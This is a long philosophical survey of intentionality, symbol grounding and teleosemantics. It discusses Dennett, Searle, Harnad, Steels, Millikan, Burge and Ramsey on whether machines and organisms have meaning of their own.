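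Let Q be the tester's physical state when it accepts a coin. In the United States, Q means that a quarter is present, so going into Q in response to a slug is a mistake. For some years American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. If somebody moves the tester to a drinks machine in Panama, it still goes into Q in response to the same objects, but now accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

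Dennett agrees with Millikan that what the tester's state means on the first day depends on why the tester is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise holder chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct, even if its counter still includes ten years of American coins. If the tester arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing. Its later states acquire the new meaning once somebody sees that it is useful and starts using it to detect quarter-balboas.

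Fodor and Searle can agree with all this, since they regard a coin tester's "mistakes" as a manner of speaking. But suppose Jones, who knows horses well, is on a planet with no horses, only "schmorses", which look just like them. When he sees one, either he mistakenly believes that it is a horse, or he correctly believes that it is a schmorse, or perhaps the move has left him with neither belief. Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about which of these is true, even if nobody could discover it. Dennett thinks the rules for interpreting the coin tester apply to Jones too.

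### The robot and the sleeper

To support this comparison, Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and can only get there by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to look after the capsule. A fixed building with a good supply of water and sunlight might protect it, but couldn't move if somebody wanted to build a motorway there. So the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant robot that can find energy and avoid danger.

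The robot has to make its own plans, because the sleeper will be unconscious. It may compete with other people's robots or form alliances with them. It will set itself new goals, some of which may take a century to achieve. Another robot might persuade it to put some other project before the sleeper's life. It will monitor its internal states and have opinions about what they mean. Anyone who thinks artefacts can have only derived intentionality must say that this robot's intentionality is derived too.

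Dennett then borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. His argument has three premises:

1. The robot's intentionality is only derived, however sophisticated the robot is, because it is an artefact that exists to serve the sleeper's purposes.
2. Natural selection built human beings as survival machines for genes, which can't plan for themselves.
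3. The difference between selection and an engineer doesn't affect whether the resulting intentionality is derived.

Dennett concludes that human intentionality is derived, like that of a robot built to protect a hibernating person. People can pursue aims that don't help their genes, but the robot can also pursue aims that don't help the sleeper, so this independence doesn't distinguish us from it.

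Dennett adds that natural selection itself represents nothing. It has no foresight, and genes can't reason. He sees this as an advantage, because each thing can then get its meaning from an earlier one without the series having to start with a mind.

The argument works only against people who accept its first premise, that the robot's intentionality is derived. Someone might agree that we are like the robot but conclude that both have original intentionality. The story gives us a reason to treat the two cases alike, but no reason to conclude that both are derived rather than original.

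### The consequences Dennett accepts

If the argument is right, we have no special authority over what our own thoughts mean. The meaning of the coin tester's state changed although nothing inside it did, and Dennett accepts that this could in principle happen to us. He also mentions the newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest for a purpose it surely doesn't understand. The philosopher Saul Kripke has expressed sympathy for the opposite view, that it would be bizarre if we didn't know directly what we mean by "plus".

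Dennett also concludes that when two interpretations of a state's function are equally well supported, there is no further fact about what the state means. Suppose a tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas of the same broad chemical family. Dennett holds that if nothing in their past use or present dispositions favours either meaning, there is no fact about which one they meant.

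Neither conclusion depends on our intentionality being derived. Dretske and the philosopher Tyler Burge had already given up the idea that we have special authority about what we mean, while insisting that there is a fact about it. Derived meaning can also be definite, since "butter" on a shopping list means butter if that is what the writer had in mind. Dennett expects ties because natural selection had no intentions that could settle what we mean. Millikan replies that a history of selection can be definite even when our evidence about it is not.

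### Whether selection is enough like an engineer

Dennett asks how literal meaning could depend on natural selection, which has intentions only metaphorically. He replies that selection can favour a trait for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts for pumping, without representing either reason. He says that nature "appreciated" the reasons for its designs in this sense.

He supports this with the enzymes that correct errors when cells make proteins. These enzymes don't recognise errors as errors, but selection favoured them because the things they remove are errors. That explanation may become false if we describe the same things differently. Dennett takes this resistance to substitution as a sign of intentionality, but it isn't a reliable one, as the example of hearts and kidneys showed. Fodor (1996), in *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin*, likewise argues that the intentionality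 of minds is quite different from the intensionality of selection, and not reducible to it. This seems right. Selection favoured hearts for pumping, but this is a fact about causes and doesn't imply that selection had any thoughts about pumping.

In *Granny versus mother nature*, Dennett replies that the absence of representation in natural selection is no objection. Darwin showed how living things could come gradually from non-living things, and Dennett thinks meaning could come from the meaningless in the same way. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that only meaning can produce meaning. But it makes "derived" a strange word for the result, since natural selection has no thoughts from which meaning could be derived.

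Fodor later rejected the comparison with design altogether. In a 2007 essay quoted on the blog Unspeak, he wrote that "there is, after all, no Mother Nature" and asked for a literal account of what selection is *for*. According to Harnad's *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (2009), Fodor held that only minds can select, so Darwin's analogy with animal breeding was misleading. A colleague of Fodor's replied in the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007) that two traits may occur together when only one of them helps to cause the reproductive advantage. That is enough to distinguish pumping from thumping without a breeder. Selection and engineering can therefore both preserve a thing because of one of its effects and not another, which is the similarity that matters to functions. The difference that matters to borrowed meaning is that only the engineer has the effect in mind.

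Millikan agrees that biologists need to talk about functions, but sees no need for "Mother Nature's mind", because nothing in natural selection resembles belief or inference. Dennett thinks biologists would miss important patterns if they gave up intentional language. Millikan replies that talk of functions already captures them.

Dennett also used the comparison against Dretske. He argued that if trial and error can give a state a function of its own during an animal's lifetime, it can do the same over the history of a species. This is a fair reply to Dretske's claim that content requires learning. But Dretske thought learning produces original content, so extending his point to selection would make the content of our innate representations original too.

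### Searle on hearts and wings

Searle rejects the comparison because he doesn't think selection gives anything a purpose. He holds that a heart has functions only insofar as we value some of its effects. In his view, then, nature has no purposes from which our thoughts could derive their meaning.

In his review of *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Dennett objects that on Searle's view, aeroplane wings are really for flying but eagles' wings are not. If one biologist says eagles' wings are adaptations for flying and another says they are racks for displaying feathers, Dennett argues, Searle can't say that either is closer to the truth. But Searle could agree that eagles have wings largely because wings kept their ancestors in the air, and that the second biologist therefore has the history wrong. He need only deny that this history makes flying something wings *ought* to do, and Dennett's objection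 doesn't show that it does.

The review is more damaging to Searle on robots. Searle suggests that consciousness evolved because it gives animals "much greater flexibility, sensitivity, and creativity". Dennett points out that flexible behaviour would then be evidence of consciousness, although Searle says elsewhere that behaviour doesn't settle whether something is conscious. A robot that had survived for four centuries by its own planning would provide a good deal of that evidence. Searle could reply, as he could about understanding, that some other mechanism might produce the same flexibility without consciousness, but he would then need another way to tell which robots are conscious.

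### What is left of the distinction

Dennett concludes that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does. He therefore keeps the distinction between original and derived intentionality, but places ours on the derived side. If selection isn't about anything, our intentionality can't derive from it, and if it is, he has to explain how a process can be about something without representing anything. He says that selection's intentionality is "just as real" as ours. That makes sense if intentionality requires only a real pattern of reasons, but anyone who doubts that such a pattern is enough for the chess-playing grid will also doubt that it is enough for selection.

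He also says that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper, because both depend on their role in a larger scheme of purposes. But their roles differ, because the paper list does nothing until somebody reads it, while the remembered list helps to steer its owner around the shop, much as the robot's states steer the robot. If what matters is whether a system uses its own representations, it doesn't matter that engineers built the robot.

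## Harnad's symbol grounding problem and the attempts to solve it

Dennett's robot can find energy and avoid danger because it has sensors and limbs. A computer that only receives and prints symbols has neither, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks this is why its symbols mean nothing to it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks how a formal system's symbols could have a meaning of their own, instead of one that depends on the people who interpret them.

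Harnad raised symbol grounding as a problem for the theory, defended by Fodor and Pylyshyn among others, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols according to rules. He didn't think it was a problem for every useful program. An automatic dictionary can do its job whether or not the words mean anything to it.

### The dictionary that goes round in circles

Many things behave as if they followed rules, so Harnad sets strict conditions for calling something a symbol system:

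- It has physical tokens with arbitrary shapes, such as marks on paper or events in a computer.
- It manipulates these tokens by explicit rules, which also consist of tokens.
- The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, not on any meaning they may have.
- Simple tokens combine into longer strings.
- People can interpret the whole system systematically, for example as describing objects and events.

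A thermostat isn't a symbol system. It turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above 70, but it contains no statement of that rule, and its states don't combine into anything like sentences. Schank's story program meets the conditions. The last condition requires only that people can interpret the symbols, as they can interpret the words in a book, so a system can satisfy it even if the symbols mean nothing to the system.

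Harnad illustrates the problem with the Chinese room and with an example of his own, a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese looks up a word and finds other Chinese words, looks those up and finds more, and never reaches anything they understand. Harnad thinks learning Chinese as a second language this way would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. People have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes, though they already knew a first language and a good deal about the world. He thinks learning Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary would be impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in much the same position. He adds that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help, a remark that now bears on language models.

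Fodor answered that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad doesn't deny this, but he thinks finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of explaining cognition. Engineers can't finish the symbol system first and then plug in a camera, because picking out the horses in a scene is much harder than storing the sentence "Horses are animals".

### From horses to zebras

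Harnad's proposal starts with the senses and works up to language:

1. A horse casts a shape on the retina, and the brain makes internal copies that preserve this shape. Harnad calls them iconic representations. By superimposing two of them and registering how much they differ, the brain can tell two horses apart or judge how alike they are.
2. Telling things apart isn't the same as recognising what they are. There are too many icons, and they shade into one another, so icons alone won't separate horses from mules and donkeys. The brain also needs detectors for the features that reliably distinguish horses from similar things. The output of such a detector is a categorical representation. Some detectors may be innate, but most develop through learning.
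3. The system attaches a name, such as "horse", to each category.
4. It combines these names into descriptions of new categories.

Suppose someone can recognise horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra. If they learn that "zebra" means "horse" plus "stripes", they can identify a zebra the first time they see one. "Zebra" gets its connection with the world from the other two words. Harnad thinks a system could build the rest of a language this way, with the help of a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

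The early steps don't produce meaning by themselves. In Harnad's view, an icon doesn't mean a horse any more than a camera image does. A network that outputs "horse" when shown horses has only a label, because it can't use the word to say anything about them. Meaning requires both the connection with horses and the ability to combine names into statements. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn the detectors in step 2 from examples, with feedback about the right names.

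One objection is that the members of many categories have no features in common. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point about games. Harnad replied that nobody had looked properly for the features, which introspection wouldn't reveal, and that abstract categories might be connected with the senses only through other words. He seems to have been right at least about horses, because neural networks have since learned to recognise them in photographs.

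The proposal explains misrepresentation less well, because it faces the disjunction problem. If a network that has never been shown a mule labels one "horse", that may not be a mistake, because its word "horse" may cover mules too. Feedback could settle this only if it came from somebody who already used "horse" to exclude mules, or if treating a mule as a horse had some bad consequence.

Harnad's remarks about gold make the difficulty clearer. He says people might have learned the word "gold" entirely from samples of fool's gold, and it would still have been the right word for what they were trying to pick out. If so, their feature detectors didn't determine what that was. Harnad doesn't explain what else might have, though teleosemantics offers one account.

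A network's training task also limits what its symbols can be about. Prem (1995), in *Dynamic Symbol Grounding, State Construction and the Problem of Teleology*, showed this in a small experiment with a repeating sequence of distorted 5-by-5-pixel pictures, one of which appeared twice in every cycle. A network sorted the pictures by similarity, and the system learned to produce names that a person had chosen for the resulting categories. Prem then trained a second network only to report whether the repeated picture was appearing for the first or second time, and built the categories from that network's internal states instead. With only a few categories available, the system could now learn names for the second network's answers but no longer for the pictures, because training had kept the distinctions that the task required and lost others.

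### How many words need grounding

If "zebra" can inherit its grounding, people need to learn only some of their words directly from experience. Harnad and several colleagues estimated how many by studying dictionaries. Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and others reported the results in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016). They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. A toy dictionary shows how this works:

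| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| big | large |
| large | big |
| animal | creature |
| creature | animal |
| horse | big animal |
| shire | large horse |

"Shire" doesn't help to define anything, so we can remove it. "Horse" then no longer helps to define anything, so we remove it too. Each of the four remaining words helps to define another, and the researchers call these four words the kernel. A reader doesn't need to know the whole kernel. Anyone who knows "big" and "animal" can work out "large" and "creature", then "horse", then "shire". One word from each circular pair is enough, so this dictionary has four smallest sets of words from which a reader can learn the rest.

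In real dictionaries, the kernel contained about 10% of the words. The smallest sets from which a reader could define all the other words contained about 1%, or 500 words in a dictionary of 50,000, and every dictionary had a huge number of such sets. Kernel words tend to be more common than the rest, and people learn them earlier. This fits Harnad's proposal, but the pattern may also arise because dictionary writers prefer simple words in their definitions.

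The results suggest that a modest amount of direct experience could support a large vocabulary. But the toy definition of "horse" also fits an elephant, and real definitions leave things out too, because dictionary writers assume that their readers already know a great deal. Somebody who knew 500 words could follow a chain of definitions to every other word and still not recognise many of the things those words stand for. The calculation also starts from 500 words that already have meanings, so it doesn't explain how they got them.

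### Whether a camera only supplies more symbols

In 1980 Searle had already considered the suggestion that sensors would make a difference, which he called the robot reply. In this reply, a computer controls a robot with a television camera, arms and legs that can walk around and hammer nails. Searle first remarks that the reply concedes his main point, since it adds causal relations with the world to symbol manipulation. He then imagines taking the computer's place inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. He is still only matching shapes, so he concludes that the robot has no intentional states.

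Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, answers that Searle has taken over only part of the robot's work. A camera is a transducer, which means that it converts one physical quantity into another, such as light into voltage. A program can simulate this but can't do it. That leaves two possibilities:

- Searle handles only the symbols that pass between the camera and the motors. He is then not doing everything the robot does, so it isn't surprising that he doesn't see what is in front of it.
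- Searle looks at the scene himself. He is then doing the camera's job, and he does see what is there.

Searle needs someone who does everything the robot does and still sees nothing, and neither case gives him one. Harnad (2001) explains in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* that the original Chinese room works because a program is the same program whatever runs it, so Searle can take the computer's place. He can't take a camera's place, because nobody can detect light just by following rules.

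Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, complains that Harnad chose transducers because they escape his Chinese room argument, not because of anything we know about how brains cause thought. Another version of this commentary contains a counterexample. Searle supposes that damage to his visual cortex has made him blind, but that the light-sensitive cells in his eyes still work and the robot uses them as its camera. He now does the transducing as well as the symbol matching. The robot says in Chinese that it has just seen a big fat Buddha, but Searle has seen nothing. If Harnad objects that the rest of the visual system matters too, Searle replies that this reduces Harnad's thesis to the trivial claim that anything identical to Searle has a mind.

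Harnad is more convincing than Searle about what the Chinese room proves. Searle calls the output of a transducer "still just syntax", but a camera's signal depends on the light by physical law, whereas only convention connects a Chinese character with Buddhas. Searle is right, though, that adding a transducer to a program isn't obviously enough for seeing. His blind man is a particular problem for Harnad, who accepts Searle's answer to the systems reply, in which a man also does all of the system's work without understanding. Harnad can say that the blind man isn't doing all the robot's work, because a robot with human abilities might need non-symbolic processes throughout, as the brain seems to. This may be true, but it isn't a positive reason to think that such a robot would mean anything by "Buddha".

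Engineers usually run neural networks like those in Harnad's proposal on digital computers, and a person could in principle do the same calculations by hand. Searle argues that the Chinese room argument therefore applies to any network defined by its computations. Harnad had acknowledged in 1990 that if simulated networks can do whatever real ones can, they are just a special kind of symbolic program. In that case, only the sensors and motors at the ends of the system are sure to be non-symbolic.

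Harnad had already responded in his 1989 paper that a program may be purely symbolic on a general-purpose computer but not when it is permanently wired to sensors and motors, because the wiring fixes what its states are connected to. This is sensible, but it makes the robot's connections with the world matter more than whether its internal process is computation. Some computer scientists saw no need for either position. Dyer, in *Intentionality and Computationalism*, concludes that neither Searle's arguments nor Harnad's appeal to transducers changes the foundations of artificial intelligence.

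### Harnad's doubts about felt meaning

Harnad also proposed a test for grounding. Turing's test requires a machine to converse in writing as a person would, and Harnad's Total Turing Test also requires a robot to do everything people can do with the things their words refer to. In 1990 he wrote that if a robot with a genuine symbol system passed such a test, the meanings of its symbols would be intrinsic to it, but that passing would not guarantee that it had "subjective meaning".

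Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, finds the test hard to reconcile with Harnad's claim that the only evidence of consciousness is private experience. If behaviour is no evidence, a more demanding test of behaviour doesn't help. Harnad defends the test by arguing that no test can guarantee a mind, but that trying to build something with all our abilities is the best way to find out which mechanisms matter.

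Searle objected to Harnad that if "grounding" just means content, we don't need the new word, and if it doesn't, grounding is irrelevant. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because grounding could help explain content without being the same thing, just as oxygen helps explain why things burn without being fire.

Harnad nevertheless conceded, in his published response to Searle, that there is only one kind of meaning, the kind a thought has when there is something it is like to think it. A grounded robot's symbols would have an advantage over the words in a book, because the robot would act in full agreement with our interpretation of them. But he asked whether their meaning was still only a "stronger" form of the meaning that depends on interpreters, and he thought that neither logic nor evidence could settle the question. He had expressed a similar doubt in a note to his 1989 paper, suggesting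 that aboutness derives from experience.

If Harnad is right, his proposal explains at most referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and the thing in the world it is about. It would explain how a robot's word picks out horses, but not how the word could mean anything to the robot. This view brings him close to the phenomenal intentionality theorists, and he accepts that it casts doubt on unconscious thoughts. But he asserts the view more than he argues for it. Someone who thinks that unconscious states can have content, as Millikan and Papineau do, could accept Harnad's account of how words connect with things and reject his doubts about whether that connection is enough for meaning.

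### Robots that invent their own words

The computer scientist Luc Steels wanted to know whether robots could ground symbols without human help. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), he notes that by the early 1970s a robot called Shakey could obey a command to go into the next room and approach a big pyramid. But programmers had worked out how Shakey's words applied to things. Later robots learned from examples, but people chose the examples and supplied the words. Steels concludes that in both cases the meanings came from human beings.

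His own robots had to produce both their categories and their words. In one experiment they played a guessing game with colours:

1. Two robots walk up to a table with several colour samples on it, and one of them, the speaker, picks a sample.
2. The speaker looks for a colour category that covers this sample and none of the others. If it has no such category, it creates a new one.
3. It says its word for the category. If it has no word, it invents one from random syllables, such as "wabado".
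4. The hearer finds the sample that best fits its own category for that word, and points to it. If the word is new to the hearer, it uses the outcome of the game to guess the meaning.
5. After a success, the robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used.

The robots started with no words and no colour categories. In a population of 20 agents, success rose over many games until it was almost total, whereas a hearer guessing among three samples would be right only a third of the time. Agents that never talked about colours also learned to tell them apart well, but their categories differed more from one another. Steels argued from these results that the grounding problem had been solved.

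The experiment goes beyond Lewis's signalling games because Steels's robots divided up the colours themselves, whereas whoever describes a Lewis game decides in advance what the states are. The robots' shared habits also provide a standard for error, since a robot can use "wabado" for a sample that the others would call something else. But the words apply only to things the robots can perceive. Steels set aside words such as "serendipity", which refer to things no sensor could detect. Harnad had hoped to ground such words by combining simpler ones.

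The designers still decided that the robots would play the game and what counted as success. In a discussion printed with the paper, the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what the agents gain by aligning their words. Steels answered that it improves their chances of communicating successfully. But nothing else the robots do depends on communicating, so his answer only refers back to the goal the designers chose. Steels himself says that differences are meaningful when they matter in some way, as the colour of a mushroom matters to someone who might eat a poisonous one, but colours don't matter to his robots in that way.

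Steels also rejects Searle's position, describing it as a demand for some special biochemical substance. This isn't quite fair, since Searle allows that other materials might work. Searle would object to the robots mainly because a man could apply their rules for raising and lowering scores without understanding "wabado". The experiments explain how a group could develop shared words for things it perceives without being taught them. That is an achievement, but it solves the grounding problem only if meaning requires nothing more.

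### Whether the designer may supply any meaning

Three years earlier, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi had set a stricter standard, which they called the zero semantic commitment condition. The designer may not build meanings into the system, and nobody may supply them from outside. The system may have other abilities, such as perceiving and computing. In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), they reviewed eight proposals, including Harnad's, and concluded that none succeeded.

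This condition excludes a network that learns "horse" from a teacher who already knows which animals are horses. It may exclude Steels's robots too, if a goal that engineers chose counts as a built-in meaning. The condition is reasonable, because an explanation of where meaning came from should not assume that meaning was already there.

However, the condition seems too strict as a requirement on each individual system. Children learn "horse" from people who already know the word, and they can still mean horses by it. Animals may also begin life with some meanings. Harnad suggests that for primates a snake innately means something to fear and avoid. Explaining this by natural selection wouldn't require assuming any earlier meaning, even though the individual animal starts with some. Taddeo and Floridi could reply that an innate snake detector is just a perceptual ability, but they would then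 need to explain how to tell a perceptual ability from a meaning.

The condition also conflates intrinsic meaning with original meaning. Harnad asked how a symbol's meaning could be intrinsic to a system rather than dependent on an interpreter. Steels, and Taddeo and Floridi, also wanted the meaning to be original, with no contribution from other minds. If a robot learned the word "horse" from people and now used it to find horses by itself, the word's meaning might be intrinsic to the robot without being original. So the human contribution to Shakey's words doesn't by itself show that they meant nothing to Shakey.

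In 2007 Taddeo and Floridi proposed their own solution, in which an artificial agent first attaches symbols to the internal states that go with its actions, so it doesn't need a teacher. But if a symbol stands for whatever internal state the agent is in, it is hard to see how the symbol could be wrong about anything outside the agent. If the symbol is about the outside world, we still need to explain which thing it is about.

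### Explanation or restatement

Some people suggest that it is hard to make a machine's symbols mean anything because the symbols are ungrounded. This only restates the difficulty if "grounded" means "having a meaning of its own". If "grounded" means connected to things by sensors and learned detectors, the suggestion is a real hypothesis and explains at least one fact about ungrounded symbols.

We can often interpret the same symbols in more than one way. The definitions in the toy dictionary fit together equally well if "big" and "large" both mean small, "animal" and "creature" both mean flower, "horse" means daisy and "shire" means small daisy, so nothing in the dictionary shows that this reading is wrong. If the word "horse" is connected to a detector that responds to horses and not to daisies, this reading is no longer plausible.

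Harnad also used the lack of grounding to explain why programs of his time made absurd mistakes. A program might describe a scene correctly and then fail to recognise that a telephone doesn't disappear when someone hangs up and leaves the room. He thought such mistakes would never stop appearing as long as programmers only added more symbols. Language models that learned only from text can now answer questions about such cases, so a lack of sensors probably didn't cause that mistake. This doesn't show that their words have meaning, but it makes poor performance a less reliable sign that a system's symbols are ungrounded.

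Grounding symbols in sensors and detectors also doesn't fully explain their content. A fuel gauge is physically connected to the petrol in the tank, but the needle means nothing to the car. A theory therefore has to explain what a system must do with a signal for the signal to mean something to it, or else show that the system must be conscious. The horse detector still faces the disjunction problem because it also responds to some mules, so the theory also needs a standard for using the word "horse" correctly.

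## What separates representing from merely being optimised

Natural selection has shaped hearts to pump blood and leaves to turn towards the sun, and engineers have designed thermostats to keep rooms warm. Few people think that a heart or a leaf is about anything, and most would hesitate over the thermostat. So optimisation can explain content only together with something that hearts lack. Searle rejects the explanation at an earlier step, because he thinks selection doesn't give a heart anything to fail at.

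### Whether selection sets any standards

Beliefs can be true or false, consistent or inconsistent. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle argues that blind causes could never produce standards like truth and consistency, and that natural selection is itself blind causation. Before Darwin, people said that a plant turns its leaves to the sun in order to survive, as if the aim caused the movement. Searle replaces this explanation with two statements. A hormone called auxin makes the leaves turn, and plants whose leaves turn are more likely to survive. In this account, survival is just something that happens, and neither statement implies that leaves *ought* to turn.

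Searle could accept that plants have the mechanism partly because it helped their ancestors, as with eagles' wings, and still say that this history helped cause the mechanism without setting a standard for how it should work.

Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, applied the argument to functions. It is a fact of nature that the heart pumps blood and that pumping keeps animals alive. Calling pumping the heart's *function* adds that survival matters, and he thinks this addition comes from us. If people believed that the most important thing was to glorify God by making thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and noisier hearts would be better. He argues that any attempt to define functions without mentioning observers faces a dilemma. A definition that mentions only causes doesn't distinguish functions from other effects, while one that mentions something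 we value, such as health or survival, makes functions depend on us.

In *Biofunctions*, Millikan (2021) in effect accepts a definition that mentions only causes. She denies that a standard has to be a value. She uses "norm" for any measure from which actual things can depart, such as an average. Someone who looks at the western sky and says "it ought to be sunny tomorrow" isn't saying that sunshine would be good. A thing's function is also a norm in this sense, and a deaf ear departs from it. Neander's definition also mentions only causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that defenders of such theories may all agree that claims about functions alone don't imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

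On this view, somebody who valued death above everything could agree that most hearts work and regret it. Searle's example of the thumping hearts therefore shows that our values determine which hearts we call *good*, but not that they determine which effect of hearts helped our ancestors survive.

The definition must not assign a function to everything that persists because of its own effects. Clouds produce rain, rain fills lakes, and lake water forms new clouds, so today's clouds exist partly because of what earlier clouds did. Millikan excludes this case by requiring competition. Hearts that pumped well left more copies than hearts that didn't, but clouds that rained didn't displace a rival kind of cloud. Producing rain is therefore not a function of clouds, and a cloud that produces none isn't malfunctioning.

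Searle's harder case is the common cold. Colds spread cold germs, and there would be no colds if they didn't, so he concludes that on definitions like Millikan's, the function of colds is to spread germs, which he thinks is absurd. But strains of virus compete, and one that makes people sneeze may spread faster than one that doesn't. If so, causing sneezes has a function for the virus. This sounds odd mainly because spreading colds is bad for us. The example shows that Millikan's notion of function isn't the everyday one, as she says herself, and illustrates her claim that it doesn't depend on what we value.

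Searle could say that the standards for beliefs are stronger than those for hearts. Someone who discovers that a belief is false has a reason to give it up, whereas a failing heart has no reason to do anything. *The normativity problem* likewise argues that functions fixed by selection cannot supply the standard of correctness that content requires, and presents this as an obstacle for cognitive science in general. But a map can be inaccurate without having reasons, and the person using it has the reason to correct it. A theory of content has to explain inaccuracy first, and a standard that is not a value seems to be enough for that. The theory still has to explain why a false belief is inaccurate but a failing heart is not.

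### What a signal has that a heart lacks

Millikan holds that a heart doesn't represent anything, for the same reason a stomach doesn't. It has no set of alternative states that a rule connects with alternative states of the world. A honeybee's dance does, because the direction and length of the straight run the dancer makes while shaking her body correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar. If a gardener has just cut the flowers down, the dance is wrong, even though the dancer and her followers have done everything as their ancestors did.

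Hearts also need suitable surroundings, such as oxygenated blood, but they need much the same surroundings at every beat. Different beats don't correspond to different places or things, whereas different bee dances do. This seems to be a real difference in organisation, and it explains why we have to look at the flowers, not the bees, to check whether a dance is accurate.

Millikan's conditions are easy to meet. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The slaps may all sound alike, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan counts the time and place of a slap as part of the signal, because they correspond to the time and place of the danger. Searle's plant may qualify too. Charles Darwin found that a grass seedling doesn't bend towards the light if an opaque cap covers its tip, although it bends lower down. The tip detects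 the light, auxin moves to the shaded side, and the cells there grow longer. So the plant has a producer, a consumer and a rule connecting the distribution of auxin with the direction of the light. Anyone who finds it absurd that auxin represents the direction of the light needs a more demanding condition.

Shea's condition is somewhat more demanding because it requires the outcome to be robust. A seedling that responded only to light would not meet it, but real shoots also respond to gravity, so they might.

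### Burge on perception and accuracy

The American philosopher Tyler Burge sets a much stricter standard for representation in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). According to *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he holds that representations are by their nature correct or incorrect, that no account in terms of functions and covariation can capture this, and that they first appear in perception. He distinguishes perception from mere sensitivity by perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive something as having the same size, shape or colour even when its effect on the senses changes.

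The size of an object's image on the retina is roughly proportional to the object's size divided by its distance. If two men are the same height and one stands a metre further away, his image is smaller, but he doesn't look like a smaller man. The visual system can't get this result from image size alone, because a one-metre post two metres away casts the same size image as a two-metre post four metres away. It has to combine image size with cues to distance. A thermostat has no comparable ability. If somebody holds a candle beside it, it switches the heating off, just as it would in a warm room.

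Burge relies on explanations from perceptual psychology of a kind that Searle rejects. Searle discusses the Ponzo illusion, in which two parallel lines of equal length lie one above the other between converging lines, and the upper one looks longer. One explanation is that the visual system takes the convergence as a sign of distance and infers that the upper line is further away and therefore longer. Searle denies that any such inferences occur. He says there is a brain mechanism, most of it still unknown, and a conscious experience of a longer line, but nothing in between has any content. He could say the same about constancy in general. His reason is the connection principle, so psychologists who reject that principle need not accept his conclusion about the illusion.

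Constancy helps explain what a state represents. If a state of the visual system stays the same across many different retinal images, and changes only when the object's real size does, it is hard to argue that the state represents one of those images. This answers much of Dretske's worry about nearby causes. But constancy seems less helpful in explaining why a state represents anything at all. A warehouse camera that measures distance as well as image size can give the true size of a parcel anywhere on the belt. If the camera doesn't represent the size, representation must require something more than constancy. If it does, an engineer could get from a thermostat to a perceiver by adding a sensor and some arithmetic.

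Burge argues separately against theories based on selection. He holds that biological success is practical, since a trait succeeds if it helps an animal survive and reproduce, but that accuracy is not practical in itself. An animal may be better off with a sense that is often wrong, as in the example of the alarm that is usually false, and perfectly accurate perception may be useless. He concludes that no biological function is the same as representing accurately. In *Burge on representation and biological function*, Vicente examines three of Burge's arguments for distinguishing the two and finds them unconvincing.

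The argument refutes the idea that a representation is true whenever it leads to something good, but Millikan and Papineau don't hold that view. On their theories, past benefits fix what an alarm means, and its truth then depends on whether there is a predator, not on whether fleeing was sensible. Selection may also have favoured constancy *because* it made perception more accurate, since an animal that misjudges the size of a gap may get stuck in it. Accuracy would then be part of what makes vision useful, though not all of it.

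Haugeland thought that biology could at most count an individual as abnormal for its species, and never a whole species as wrong. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, describe his example of birds that live among butterflies. Most of the poisonous butterflies are yellow, and the birds have evolved a detector for yellow that stops them attacking. Red and green stripes also set it off, although butterflies with that pattern are generally edible. Haugeland says we can't call this a mistake, because every normal bird responds the same way.

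But a selection theory can call the birds' refusal of striped butterflies an error. Refusing a butterfly has helped these birds only when it was poisonous, so on Millikan's theory the detector wrongly represents the striped ones as poisonous. Neander could say that it represents them as yellow, because selection favoured the detector for responding to yellow. The number of birds that share the error makes no difference. Haugeland also thought that a creature represents things objectively only if it is committed to their having stable, consistent properties, which it could check in different ways. The birds have no such commitment. Mann and Pain reply that he never shows that such a commitment couldn't itself depend on functions.

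### Whether calling something a representation explains anything

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey asks what a state must do in a system to be worth calling a representation, and complains that many theories in cognitive science don't explain this. When someone pulls the trigger of a gun, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge. The pin's movement is reliably connected with the trigger, and the designers intended it to be, but nobody thinks it represents anything, because it is just a link in a chain of causes. Ramsey thinks the same is true of a thermostat's metal strip, and of many brain cells that scientists describe as "detectors".

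Ramsey accepts maps and models as representations. Suppose two toy cars can get round an S-shaped track. One has rods at the sides that turn the wheels whenever they touch a wall. The other has a groove inside it, cut to the shape of the track, and a pin that moves along the groove and turns the wheels. If somebody straightened the track, the second car would go on steering round bends that were no longer there. Ramsey would say that only this car contains a representation, because we can't explain its success without mentioning that the groove matches the track.

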